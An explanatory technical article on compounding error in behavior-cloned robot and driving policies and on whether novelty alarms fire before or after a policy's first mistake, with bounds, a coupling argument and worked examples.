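# Compounding error in behavior cloning and why novelty alarms can come too late

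## Copied policies, novelty alarms and the order of events in a failure

Behavior cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behavior. An expert performs a task many times while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the expert's action at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called a policy, that takes the sensor readings as input and gives the expert's action as output. This turns driving a car or folding a towel into ordinary supervised learning, the same kind used to train a program to label photographs, and it needs no score for good or bad behavior. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists behavior cloning as one of three foundational approaches to imitation learning, which covers methods that learn from an expert's example.

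A cloned policy is most reliable in situations the expert also encountered, but its own mistakes can take it into other situations. One safeguard is an alarm that fires when sensor readings are unlike those in the expert's recordings, so that the machine stops or a person steps in. If the mistake causes the unfamiliar readings, however, the alarm fires only after the mistake. How much this matters depends on how long the situation stays repairable and whether some other signal would have fired sooner.

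### A driver who never strays

Suppose a policy learns to keep a car in its lane by copying a careful driver. A dashboard camera records a few hundred kilometres of her driving, and a logger pairs each image with the angle of the steering wheel. Because she drives well, every image shows the lane from its middle. The policy fits these pairs closely, but at some point after it takes control, it steers a degree too far to the right. The car is now twenty centimetres off centre, and the lane markings look slightly skewed in the image. The recordings contain no image like this one, so they contain no example of the small correction to the left that any driver would make. The policy outputs a steering angle anyway. That angle may happen to be a good one, or it may add to the drift and make the next image even less like the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) describe the same mechanism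 in general terms in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, where the total error grows, in the worst case, with the square of the length of the task.

The problem is nearly as old as behavior cloning. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a modified Chevrolet van. The version in Pomerleau (1989), *ALVINN*, took a coarse camera image and a laser range reading and gave one of 45 steering directions. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. It had learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, which included off-centre views because the drawing program varied the vehicle's position relative to the road centre. Pomerleau also considered training the network on real images while a person drove. He warned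 that it would then need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that ALVINN could learn to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, explained how he supplied the examples of recovering from errors that the driver's data lacked. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, to simulate the view if the van were up to 1.75 metres off its line. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each shifted view, so one image gave fifteen training examples. This method works because a road's simple geometry makes it possible to simulate the view from slightly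 to one side. Simulating what a camera would show after a gripper has half closed on a towel is much harder.

### Where unfamiliar sights come from

The skewed lane is an example of policy-induced shift, in which the policy's own actions change the states it encounters. A state is the actual situation, such as the car's position, heading and speed, while the camera image is an observation of it. Here the policy has moved the car to a new position, but the road, the light and the camera are unchanged.

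External shift comes from the environment. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this kind of shift by raising the camera 10 centimetres partway through a simulated robot task, as if something had bumped it. One way to tell the two kinds of shift apart is to imagine the expert controlling the same run. The expert would also have encountered the moved camera, but never the skewed lane. In practice the two kinds mix, because a bumped camera can cause the first wrong action, and the policy's own actions then cause part of the shift that follows. The distinction still matters for any alarm because external shift can begin while the policy is still acting correctly.

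### Scores, thresholds and runs known to be good

A novelty alarm fires when a novelty score, which measures how much the current observation differs from the training observations, rises above a threshold. The score might be the distance between a compressed version of the current camera image and the nearest cluster of training images. Xu and colleagues reason that because demonstrations are successes, a run that is going wrong should look different from them. The alarm can therefore be built without collecting examples of failure, which can take too many forms to list.

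Calibration sets the alarm's threshold using runs known to be good. The false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, is the share of good runs in which the alarm fires, so the choice of good runs matters. An expert's runs may well be tidier than a policy's successful ones, in which case a threshold based on the expert's runs would flag the policy's harmless wobbles as novel. Xu and colleagues calibrate on successful runs of the policy itself.

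A common way to set the threshold is conformal calibration, which takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs that played no part in building the score. With 99 such runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th of the 99 peaks, counting from the lowest. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions, its score has at most a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, since an alarm that never fires also meets the bound.

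*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for household robots with a guarantee about unnecessary first interventions in successful runs. The paper states that this guarantee does not cover failure detection or any change in conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing detection as well would require failed runs for calibration. Changes in conditions also matter in practice. Xu and colleagues calibrated alarms on real robot arms in the familiar setting and then changed the scene, for instance by crumpling the towel that the robot had to fold. Some of the alarms then marked most runs as failures, including successful ones. The researchers suspect that the successful runs had themselves become worse, with slow and jerky movements, so it is a little unclear how many of these alarms were false.

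### Letting the learner make the mistakes

Pomerleau's shifted images supplied examples of recoveries that the human driver never had to perform. Interactive imitation learning obtains such examples by letting the learner make mistakes. In DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, the policy first learns from the expert's recordings. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. The policy retrains on the old and new data together, and the process repeats. The data now include the car twenty centimetres off centre, paired with the expert's correction. In early rounds, the expert may also control the car part of the time, because a poor policy would otherwise reach states that a better one would never visit. In other variants, the expert takes over when something looks wrong, and a gating rule decides when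 control changes hands. A novelty alarm can serve as that rule, but if it triggers late, the expert takes over a car that is already close to the verge.

### Four times in a failed run

Suppose that the lane-keeping policy acts ten times a second and that one of its runs ends in the ditch. With invented step numbers, the run might go like this:

| Time | What happens | In the lane-keeping run |
|---|---|---|
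| $e$, first error | The policy's action first departs from what the expert would have done | Step 40: it steers slightly right where the driver would hold straight |
| $a$, alarm time | The monitor's score first crosses its threshold | Step 55: the lane looks skewed enough to count as novel |
| $f$, failure onset | An observer can first see that the task is going wrong | Step 70: a tyre touches the line |
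| $r$, point of no return | The last step at which the available interventions can still save the task | Step 80: a hard turn would still keep the car on the road |

The lead time, $r - a$, is how long after the alarm an intervention can still succeed. Here it is 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

The alarm time is easy to establish. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines it as the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if the alarm never fires, so a missed failure counts as an infinitely late alarm. The first error is much harder to establish, because someone has to ask an expert at every step what they would have done in the same state and compare that with what the policy did. Two good drivers also steer differently, so $e$ depends on how large a departure from the expert's action counts as an error.

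Marking even the visible onset of a failure takes labor. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) describe step-by-step failure labels as expensive and hard to collect at scale. They argue that a label for the whole run is a poor substitute because failed runs contain much normal action. For example, a robot that has to put a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot properly and fail only when setting it down.

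Finding the point of no return requires replaying the run and intervening. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) did this in *PREFAIL* with a robot arm that carries a box on a flat plate at full speed, with only friction holding the box in place. They repeated the same motion, triggered the emergency stop at different moments, and used binary search to narrow down the last moment at which stopping still prevented a fall. They compare stopping later to braking a car when a collision is already unavoidable. The point of no return therefore comes before the fall, but a sharp observer might notice the box sliding even before that point.

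Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, generalized the idea. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps and restarted it several times from each saved point. They then looked for the latest point from which an available intervention succeeded with sufficient probability, one half in their main analysis. Of 66 failed runs of one policy, 14 contained such a point when the policy carried on, and 33 did when a fixed recovery manoeuvre came first. So $r$ depends on both the situation and the intervention, and some runs have no $r$ for a given intervention. It can also fall well before anything looks wrong. When the policy carried on, among runs with both a recoverable point and a later drop, the last recoverable point came a median of 34 steps before the robot dropped the object. These runs were simulated, and every failed run ended by running out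 of time, so the figure may not carry over to a physical robot.

### Early for what?

An alarm can be early relative to three of these events. If it fires before the first error ($a < e$), it can prevent the mistake. If it fires before the visible failure ($a < f$), it can alert a supervisor to a problem that nobody can see yet. If it fires before the point of no return ($a < r$), it leaves some time for a rescue. The alarm at step 55 comes 15 steps after the error, 15 steps before the visible failure and 25 steps before the point of no return, so the car can still be saved.

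Whether 25 steps are enough depends on who responds. In the physical-robot experiments of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. The operator only had to end failed attempts, not rescue them, so an alert supervisor might be quicker. Without an alarm, a supervisor with the same delay would see the tyre on the line at step 70 and take the wheel at step 90, ten steps too late. If the same person reacted to the alarm, they would take the wheel at step 75.

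Automated responses to an alarm also take time. Many robot policies issue an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out at least in part before the policy uses a new observation. When the monitor of Liu and colleagues fires, the robot continues the old chunk while the model computes a replacement, which can't change what the robot does in the meantime.

Any comparison of how early two alarms fire also has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed, because an alarm that fires at the first step of every run will be early for every failure. Shangguan and colleagues came close to this case when they tried several novelty-based alarms on their fast-moving arm. The alarms caught every failure, but in simulation more than six in ten of the alarms raised came in runs that did not fail.

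The order of $f$ and $r$ also varies. On a wet bend, the tyres may lose their grip at step 50, two seconds before a passenger notices anything. An alarm at step 55 then comes well before the visible failure but too late to prevent it. If a robot drops a block within easy reach, the failure is visible immediately, but an alarm several steps later still leaves time to pick the block up. When a single wrong action can't be undone, as when a gripper crushes an egg, the point of no return coincides with the first error, so an alarm is useful only if it comes before that error.

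## The argument that a novelty alarm follows the mistake

An alarm can save the egg only if it fires before the gripper squeezes too hard. There is a limit to how often a novelty alarm can do this, because until a policy makes its first error, it passes through states the expert would have reached, where a novelty score is meant to stay low. The same fact also explains why cloned policies do badly on long tasks.

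### How one error costs many steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. To derive this, suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state taken from the expert's runs. An engineer can estimate it from demonstrations held out of training.

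Assume for now that this chance is $\varepsilon$ at every step. A learner that has made no error so far is in a state that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that its first error comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up these chances for the first $t$ steps gives

$$P(e \le t) \le t\varepsilon.$$

After the first error, $\varepsilon$ no longer tells us anything, because it describes only the expert's states. In the worst case the learner never finds its way back and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, where the expert would have paid nothing. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is then at most $P(e \le t)$, and the total over the whole task is at most

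$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

The theorem, as Ross and colleagues restate it, is $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. It lacks the factor of one half because it fixes only the average error rate over the steps. All the errors might fall on the first step, which the learner would then get wrong with probability $T\varepsilon$, and each error would spoil all $T$ steps. Such a learner's expected total cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$, as in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the bound can't be improved in general.

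For a task of 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance of an error-free run is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90, if the chance of an error stays the same at each step until one happens. If the learner never recovers, the expected number of steps it spends off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9.$$

A program that labels 100 unrelated photographs with the same error rate makes 0.1 mistakes on average, because a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph. Only about one driving run in ten contains an error, but a run that does spends about 51 steps off course on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected number of steps off course to 18.8, nearly four times as many. The growth eventually slows because a run can't spend more steps off course than it contains. At 1,000 steps, the expected number is 368. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is then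 1,000, the length of the whole run, so it no longer gives any information about the loss.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step can make a much longer task feasible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of language models, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also assume a constant accuracy per step and no self-correction. They compute the length at which a given share of runs is still free of errors. For half the runs and an accuracy of 0.999, this is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.999$, or about 693 steps. Raising the accuracy to 0.9999, a change that hardly shows up in a test of single steps, increases the length tenfold, to about 6,931 steps.

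The assumption that the learner never recovers is harsh, but occasional lucky recoveries don't help much. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for its expected number of mistakes fits a program that has to repeat a yes or a no and accidentally flips it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. A second flip cancels the first, so the program can recover by luck. Over the same 100 steps and with the same error rate, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 4.9 without recovery, because a second flip rarely comes soon enough to help. This result doesn't cover a learner that has practised recovering.

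### Two cars with the same luck

The first step of that proof also limits alarms. This section derives the version for alarms using a coupling, a standard technique in probability theory that runs two random processes on the same random draws to compare them step by step.

Suppose an expert and a learner drive identical cars from the same starting state $s_1$, with the same wind, gravel and sensor noise. The next state is $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, u_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action (distinct from the alarm time $a$) and $u_t$ is the random draw shared by both cars. If the cars are in the same state and take the same action, they move to the same next state. The learner takes its first wrong action at step $e$, so the cars are in the same state at every step up to and including $e$. The camera image to which the learner responds with that action is therefore the same one the expert's camera would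 have recorded.

Now fit the same alarm to both cars. Its score at any step depends only on the observations so far, which means it has the same value in both cars through step $e$. If the alarm fires in the learner's car by step $e$, it also fires in the expert's car. When the engineer measures false alarms on expert runs, the alarm fires in a share $\alpha$ of those runs by definition. So, counting only runs in which the learner makes an error,

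$$P(a \le e) \le \alpha.$$

An alarm at step $e$ still counts as early here, because the monitor can compute its score before the car takes the action. In the lane-keeping run, the image at step 40 shows the lane from its middle. Any alarm that stops the learner because of that image would also stop the careful driver at the same spot.

Suppose next that a share $p$ of the learner's runs fail, and that the expert would have succeeded in every one of them. Each failed run then contains an error, and

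$$P(a \le e \mid \text{failure}) \le \frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most about 50 of 1,000 runs can have an alarm by step $e$. Those 50 alarms can precede at most 10% of the failures if 500 runs fail, but up to half of them if only 100 runs fail.

| Share of runs that fail ($p$) | Largest share of failures with an alarm by step $e$, if $\alpha = 0.05$ | The same, if $\alpha = 0.01$ |
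|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |

So the limit is severe for a bad policy and weak for a good one. An alarm can reach it only by spending every one of its alarms on a run that is about to go wrong. Let $A$ stand for the event that the alarm fires in the expert's car. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \le e \mid \text{failure}) \le P(A \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\alpha}{p}\,P(\text{failure} \mid A).$$

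The last factor is the share of alarms in the expert's car for which the learner, given the same luck, would have failed. If the alarm is unrelated to the learner's weaknesses, this share is $p$, and the alarm precedes at most a share $\alpha$ of the failures, or 5% in the example. If 30% of its alarms fall on such runs and $p = 0.1$, it precedes at most 15% of the failures. To prevent first errors, an alarm must work through this factor, by firing in the expert-like states where this particular learner is about to err.

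Cohen (2021) proved a related result for a more general setting, in which the environment never restarts and both the environment and the demonstrator may behave randomly. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for more data. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control, such as the firing of an alarm that rarely fires for the demonstrator, its probability is then bounded with the imitator in control.

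### Which alarms the limit covers

The coupling applies to any alarm score calculated from the observations, whether the score is a distance between images, a prediction of what will happen next, or the disagreement among several copies of the policy about what to do. An engineer could calculate any of these in the expert's car, with the learner's policy switched on but disconnected from the wheel. Replacing novelty with another such signal therefore doesn't avoid the limit, but it may still help a lot if the new signal is better at identifying the states where the learner is about to err.

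The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which runs are used to measure it, though. Imagine a perfect alarm that fires at step $e$ of every failed run and never fires in a successful one. Its false-alarm rate is zero on the policy's own successful runs, but at least $p$ on expert runs, because the expert passes through the same treacherous states and handles them correctly. The $\alpha/p$ limit therefore applies when $\alpha$ is measured on expert runs. It doesn't constrain an alarm calibrated on the policy's successful runs, which is how Xu and colleagues calibrate theirs.

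This freedom doesn't help a novelty score much. Its builders fit it to the expert's recordings so that it stays low in states like those, and the expert would have reached the state at step $e$. The main exception is when the recordings contain few examples of that state, since the lack of data may then cause both the error and a high score.

An engineer can test an alarm's timing without letting the learner drive. Held-out demonstrations record the expert's action at every step. If the policy is deterministic, the first step at which its proposed action differs from the recorded one is also where it would have made its first error had it been driving under the same conditions. Running the demonstrations through both the policy and the monitor therefore gives $e$ and the alarm's position relative to it. The test can't show what happens after the first error, because the demonstration continues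 with the expert's actions.

After step $e$, the limit no longer applies, and a novelty alarm may fire quickly, depending on how fast the error changes what the camera shows. If the lapse at step 40 leaves the car pointing one degree to the right at 10 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres per second. An alarm that allows 25 centimetres of drift, because careful drivers also weave a little, fires after about 1.4 seconds, or at step 55 if there are ten steps per second. Halving the tolerance would halve the delay, but the alarm would then go off for more of the careful drivers too.

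### Drift, random experts and moved cameras

Steering angles vary continuously, so a learner almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. If any difference counts as an error, every action is an error. Then $\varepsilon$ is 1, the first error comes at step 1, and neither the quadratic bound nor the coupling is informative. One fix is to count an action as an error only if it differs from the expert's by more than some tolerance. The two cars then no longer coincide before step $e$, but they may stay close together.

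How close depends on whether the task corrects small deviations or magnifies them. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two cars' states at step $t$. Suppose that a tolerated deviation moves the next state by at most $b$, and that one step under the expert's control multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $L$. Then $d_{t+1} \le L d_t + b$, and because the cars start together,

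$$d_{t+1} \le b\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \ne 1).$$

A good driver steers back towards the middle of the lane, which makes $L$ less than 1. If $L = 0.9$, the cars never get more than $10b$ apart. As long as the score changes smoothly with the state, the argument about alarms still holds with a small correction, in which $\alpha$ becomes the false-alarm rate at a slightly lower threshold. Balancing a broom on a fingertip may be more like $L = 1.1$, for which the bound after 50 steps is about $1{,}164b$. Deviations that are each too small to count as errors can then add up to a state that no one ever demonstrated, and the alarm may fire before any single action looks wrong. In that case there is no first error, and the alarm may or may not detect the drift in time.

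Experts who vary their actions cause a different difficulty. A driver who passes a parked van sometimes early and sometimes late has no single correct action at each step. The coupling can still work if the shared random draws make the two cars' actions agree as often as possible, with $e$ as the first step where they disagree. But no one could find that step in a recording, because the learner's action may be one the expert also takes on other days.

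The argument also assumes that the environment hasn't changed. If someone has bumped the camera, the relevant $\alpha$ is the share of expert runs with the bumped camera that set off the alarm. That share could be close to 1, so the alarm could fire well before the policy's first error.

### A challenge to the quadratic bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) dispute that behavior cloning has to do this badly on long tasks. They analyze training with log loss, which penalizes the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a demonstration measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of actions was under the policy. Their guarantee therefore concerns whole runs, and under certain assumptions the extra factor of $T$ disappears.

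A simple case shows where the factor goes. Suppose training has to choose among $N$ deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's own. For each candidate, let $q$ be the chance that it disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert run. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout $n$ independent demonstrations is $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-qn}$ (here $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the demonstrations therefore rule out every candidate for which

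$$q > \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

A policy that survives makes an error in at most this share of its runs, and each such run loses at most $T$ steps. The expected loss is therefore at most $T\ln(N/\delta)/n$, which grows in proportion to $T$. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on $q$ is about 0.017, so the expected loss is at most 1.7 steps in a task of 100 steps and 17 in a task of 1,000. In the older analysis, the same 0.017 would be a limit on the error rate per step and would be multiplied by $T^2$. The bound for the 100-step task would then be 168 lost steps, which is more than the task contains.

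This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose theorem holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration contains more steps that can expose a bad candidate. Their comparison is often more natural in practice, because recording a longer task also means recording more actions.

However, this result assumes that the set of policies training can choose from includes the expert's, which may be false if the driver reacts to a siren and the policy has only a camera. It also assumes that the policy applies the same rule at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows so fast that $\ln N$ is proportional to $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. The fast improvement with $n$ also requires a deterministic expert. If the expert's actions vary, the general bound shrinks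 only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its size depends on how much the expert's results vary.

If the assumptions hold, the learner makes fewer errors, but the order of events in each failed run is the same as before. The coupling does not depend on $T^2$, and $P(a \le e) \le \alpha$ holds for both well-trained and poor policies. The upper bound on the share of failures does change. In the example, at most 17 of 1,000 runs would fail, which is fewer than the 50 alarms that $\alpha = 0.05$ allows, so the limit no longer prevents an alarm from preceding every failure. At least 33 of those 50 alarms would then interrupt runs that would have succeeded. For good policies, the objection to novelty alarms must therefore depend on which states trigger them rather than on the counting argument.

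### The same shift in language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns by issuing commands and reading the results, and developers often train a student model to copy a teacher model's recorded runs. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, point out that the student's later input includes its own earlier output and the files it has changed. They represented the runs of software-repair agents as points in a space and found that the mismatch between student and teacher grew over the course of a run. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let students work on 100 repair tasks and, in the situations the students reached, compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to each next piece of text. For students trained only on the teacher's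 runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126. It stayed near 0.10 for students whose training included situations they had reached themselves. They attribute the rise to situations that the teacher's runs don't cover, though overfitting to those runs might also contribute.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of an error on the next one. Sinha and colleagues isolated it by planting wrong answers in the history of a model that was keeping a running total of numbers from a list. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models were susceptible too, unless they reasoned before answering. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. The difficulty of each turn probably matters as well, because *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written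 counter, which only goes up by one each time, stays accurate where the running total fails. A wrong total looks much like a right one, so a novelty alarm may miss the problem even after the first error, although redoing the addition would expose it immediately.

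## The argument that novelty can come before the mistake

The coupling argument assumes that the expert and the learner act in the same unchanging environment, and that a state is familiar if the expert would have reached it. Both assumptions can fail, because the environment may change during a run and the recordings contain only some of the states an expert would reach. Even an alarm that follows the first error may leave time for a rescue.

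### When the scene changes first

After someone bumps the camera, the alarm may fire while the policy is still steering correctly, because the coupling places no useful limit on it. In most of their simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues raised the camera just after step 50, so an alarm at step 51 would come before every error the move caused. On physical robots, they changed the scene before the run began, so an alarm could fire at the first step. One robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel when the recordings showed only white and grey ones, and another had to fold a towel that lay beside an unfamiliar blue spatula.

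However, a changed scene is a poor predictor of failure. Bumping the camera lowered one type of policy's success rate from 98% to 84% at moving a can between bins, from 85% to 63% at passing a hammer from one arm to another, and from 77% to 53% at assembling a small frame. More than half of the runs still succeeded in each of these tasks. An alarm that fired at every bump would give early warning of all the failures that began after it, but in every 100 can runs with a bump, it would also interrupt 84 that would have succeeded.

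*EqC* (2026), a paper on lifelong robot learning, defines failure detection separately from novelty detection. It labels each run only by its outcome, because an adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene, and an unnecessary takeover disrupts its work. It adds that runs in ordinary set-ups often fail, for instance because an object slips or something blocks the camera's view.

### States missing from the recordings

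Novelty can also come before the mistake when the environment has not changed. The expert would have reached the state where the learner makes its first error, but may not have reached it in any of the recorded runs.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how much such gaps reduce performance in a task with a finite number $|S|$ of states. The learner receives $N$ demonstrations by a deterministic expert. If a demonstration visited a state at a given step, the learner copies the expert's action. It has to guess only in states that no demonstration visited at that step, so all its errors occur there. An alarm that fires in exactly those states would go off no later than the first error in every run that contains one.

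The next step is to calculate how often a run reaches a missing state. Suppose the expert has probability $p$ of being in a certain state at a certain step. The chance that all $N$ demonstrations miss it is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that they miss it and a new expert run then reaches it is

$$p(1-p)^N \le \frac{4}{9N}.$$

This chance is small for common states, which the demonstrations almost always include, and also for very rare ones, which a new run hardly ever reaches. It peaks at $p = 1/(N+1)$. Adding it up over all the states gives an average error rate per step of at most $4|S|/(9N)$. By Ross and Bagnell's theorem, the expected loss over $T$ steps is then at most

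$$\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}.$$

The paper writes $H$ for $T$ and gives the rate as $|S|H^2/N$, leaving out the constant. The loss halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. It still grows with the square of the length because the analysis allows the correct action in a state to differ from step to step, so visiting a state at step 10 doesn't show the correct action there at step 11. Foster, Block and Misra found that quadratic growth returns under the same condition. For experts who vary their actions, Rajaraman and colleagues proved a similar bound with an extra factor of $\log N$, using a learner that copies the recorded action frequencies.

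They also proved that no learner can beat the $|S|H^2/N$ rate in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert about the states it reaches during training. Their proof uses a task with many rare states, each with the most dangerous probability, $1/(N+1)$. Any wrong action sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the run.

In such a task, an alarm is useful only if it comes before the learner acts on its guess, and an alarm on missing states does. If the expert takes over at every alarm, the learner never makes an error. By the same sum as before, the expert takes over at most $4|S|T/(9N)$ times per run on average, which is 0.09 times with 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations. Without takeovers, the bound on the loss is 8.9 steps.

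### Twenty obstacles on a bend

An alarm that fires in every state missing from the training data will also fire in states where the learner would have guessed correctly. Suppose the lane-keeping car comes to a bend where the lane is clear in 80% of runs. In the other runs it meets one of 20 obstacles, each appearing in 1% of runs. The expert always passes a given obstacle on the same side. A policy trained without that obstacle picks the correct side half the time.

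With 100 demonstrations, the chance that a particular obstacle is missing is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. On average, about seven of the 20 obstacles are missing, and a new run meets one of these with probability 7.3%. The alarm fires in all of those runs. In half of them, or 3.7% of all runs, the policy would have chosen the wrong side, and the alarm always comes in time. In the other half, the alarm interrupts a policy that would have chosen correctly.

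This result is consistent with the $\alpha/p$ limit. The alarm would fire in 7.3% of expert runs, twice the share of runs in which the learner errs, so it would fire often enough that it could cover every error. Its firings are also concentrated in the states where this learner has to guess.

Real policies do more than guess, which makes the alarm less useful. A fallen branch looks much like a fallen pole, so a policy trained on the pole may steer around the branch correctly. If the policy handles nine out of ten obstacles missing from its training data, errors fall to 0.7% of runs. The alarm still fires in 7.3% of runs, and nine out of ten alarms are now false.

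A camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, so almost every new image would be missing from a finite list of recorded states. A working monitor therefore needs a novelty score and a threshold instead of a list.

### Drift that shows before it is fatal

An alarm that comes after the first error may still be early enough, as in the lane-keeping run. In a task that magnifies small deviations, a novelty score may even rise as the policy drifts, before any single action counts as wrong.

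In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) build an alarm on this idea. They observe that recent policies can often handle a brief or mild departure from familiar observations, but they argue that several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause compounding errors from which the policy can't recover. Their alarm therefore responds to persistent novelty.

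Some failures involve little drift. In examples that Xu and colleagues compared with camera images, the score jumped when a square nut slipped out of the gripper and when two robot arms dropped a hammer between them, by which point anyone watching could see the failure.

### Two ways to score novelty

Römer and colleagues use random network distillation, a method that other researchers first proposed to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Their version starts with the policy's own encoder, the part of the policy that compresses camera images and other readings into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two further networks take the embedding as input. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the target's output on observations from successful runs. The score for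 an observation $O_t$ is the distance between their outputs:

$$s(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert_2.$$

The predictor can learn to match the target's arbitrary outputs on its training data, which comes from successful runs, but nothing makes the two networks agree elsewhere. A large distance between their outputs therefore suggests that the observation is unlike those from successful runs.

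The monitor then adds up the latest $w$ scores:

$$\eta_t = s(O_t) + s(O_{t-1}) + \dots + s(O_{t-w+1}),$$

where $t$ counts the moments at which the policy takes a new observation. The alarm's threshold can also vary over the run, because the usual size of the sum changes as the task proceeds. Suppose that a familiar observation scores 1, an unfamiliar one scores 3, the window holds five scores and the threshold is 10. One unfamiliar observation raises the sum from 5 to 7, which is too little to trigger the alarm. A second in a row raises it to 9 and a third to 11, at which point the alarm fires. If the robot acts ten times a second and the policy takes a new observation every eight actions, the alarm comes 1.6 seconds after the first unfamiliar observation. The window thus suppresses isolated false alarms at the cost of some lead time.

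Xu and colleagues propose a different score, logpZO. It relies on flow matching, a technique for training a network to turn one kind of data gradually into another, in this case observations into random noise. Training pairs an observation $O$ with a draw $Z$ of standard Gaussian noise and considers points on the straight line between them:

$$O[s] = O + s(Z - O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

From any such point, the network learns to predict the direction and length of the whole line, so that $f_\theta(O[s], s) \approx Z - O$. When a new observation arrives, the monitor takes a single step from it to an estimate of the noise, and the score is the squared length of that estimate:

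$$\hat Z = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert_2^2.$$

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should map to something resembling Gaussian noise. The density of such noise is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert Z \rVert^2/2)$, so longer vectors are less probable. An unfamiliar observation starts where the network was not trained and may end up far from the centre. Calculating the probability of the observation itself would also require a term for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space. That term is hard to estimate when observations contain many numbers, so Xu and colleagues expected the score to work better without it.

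The single step arguably changes what the score measures. If training draws the noise independently of the observation, the best prediction of $Z - O$ from $O$ alone is $-O$, because the noise has mean zero. A perfectly trained network would then map every familiar observation to zero instead of to a typical noise vector. A high score would mean the network failed to cancel an observation unlike those in its training data, which is close to what random network distillation measures.

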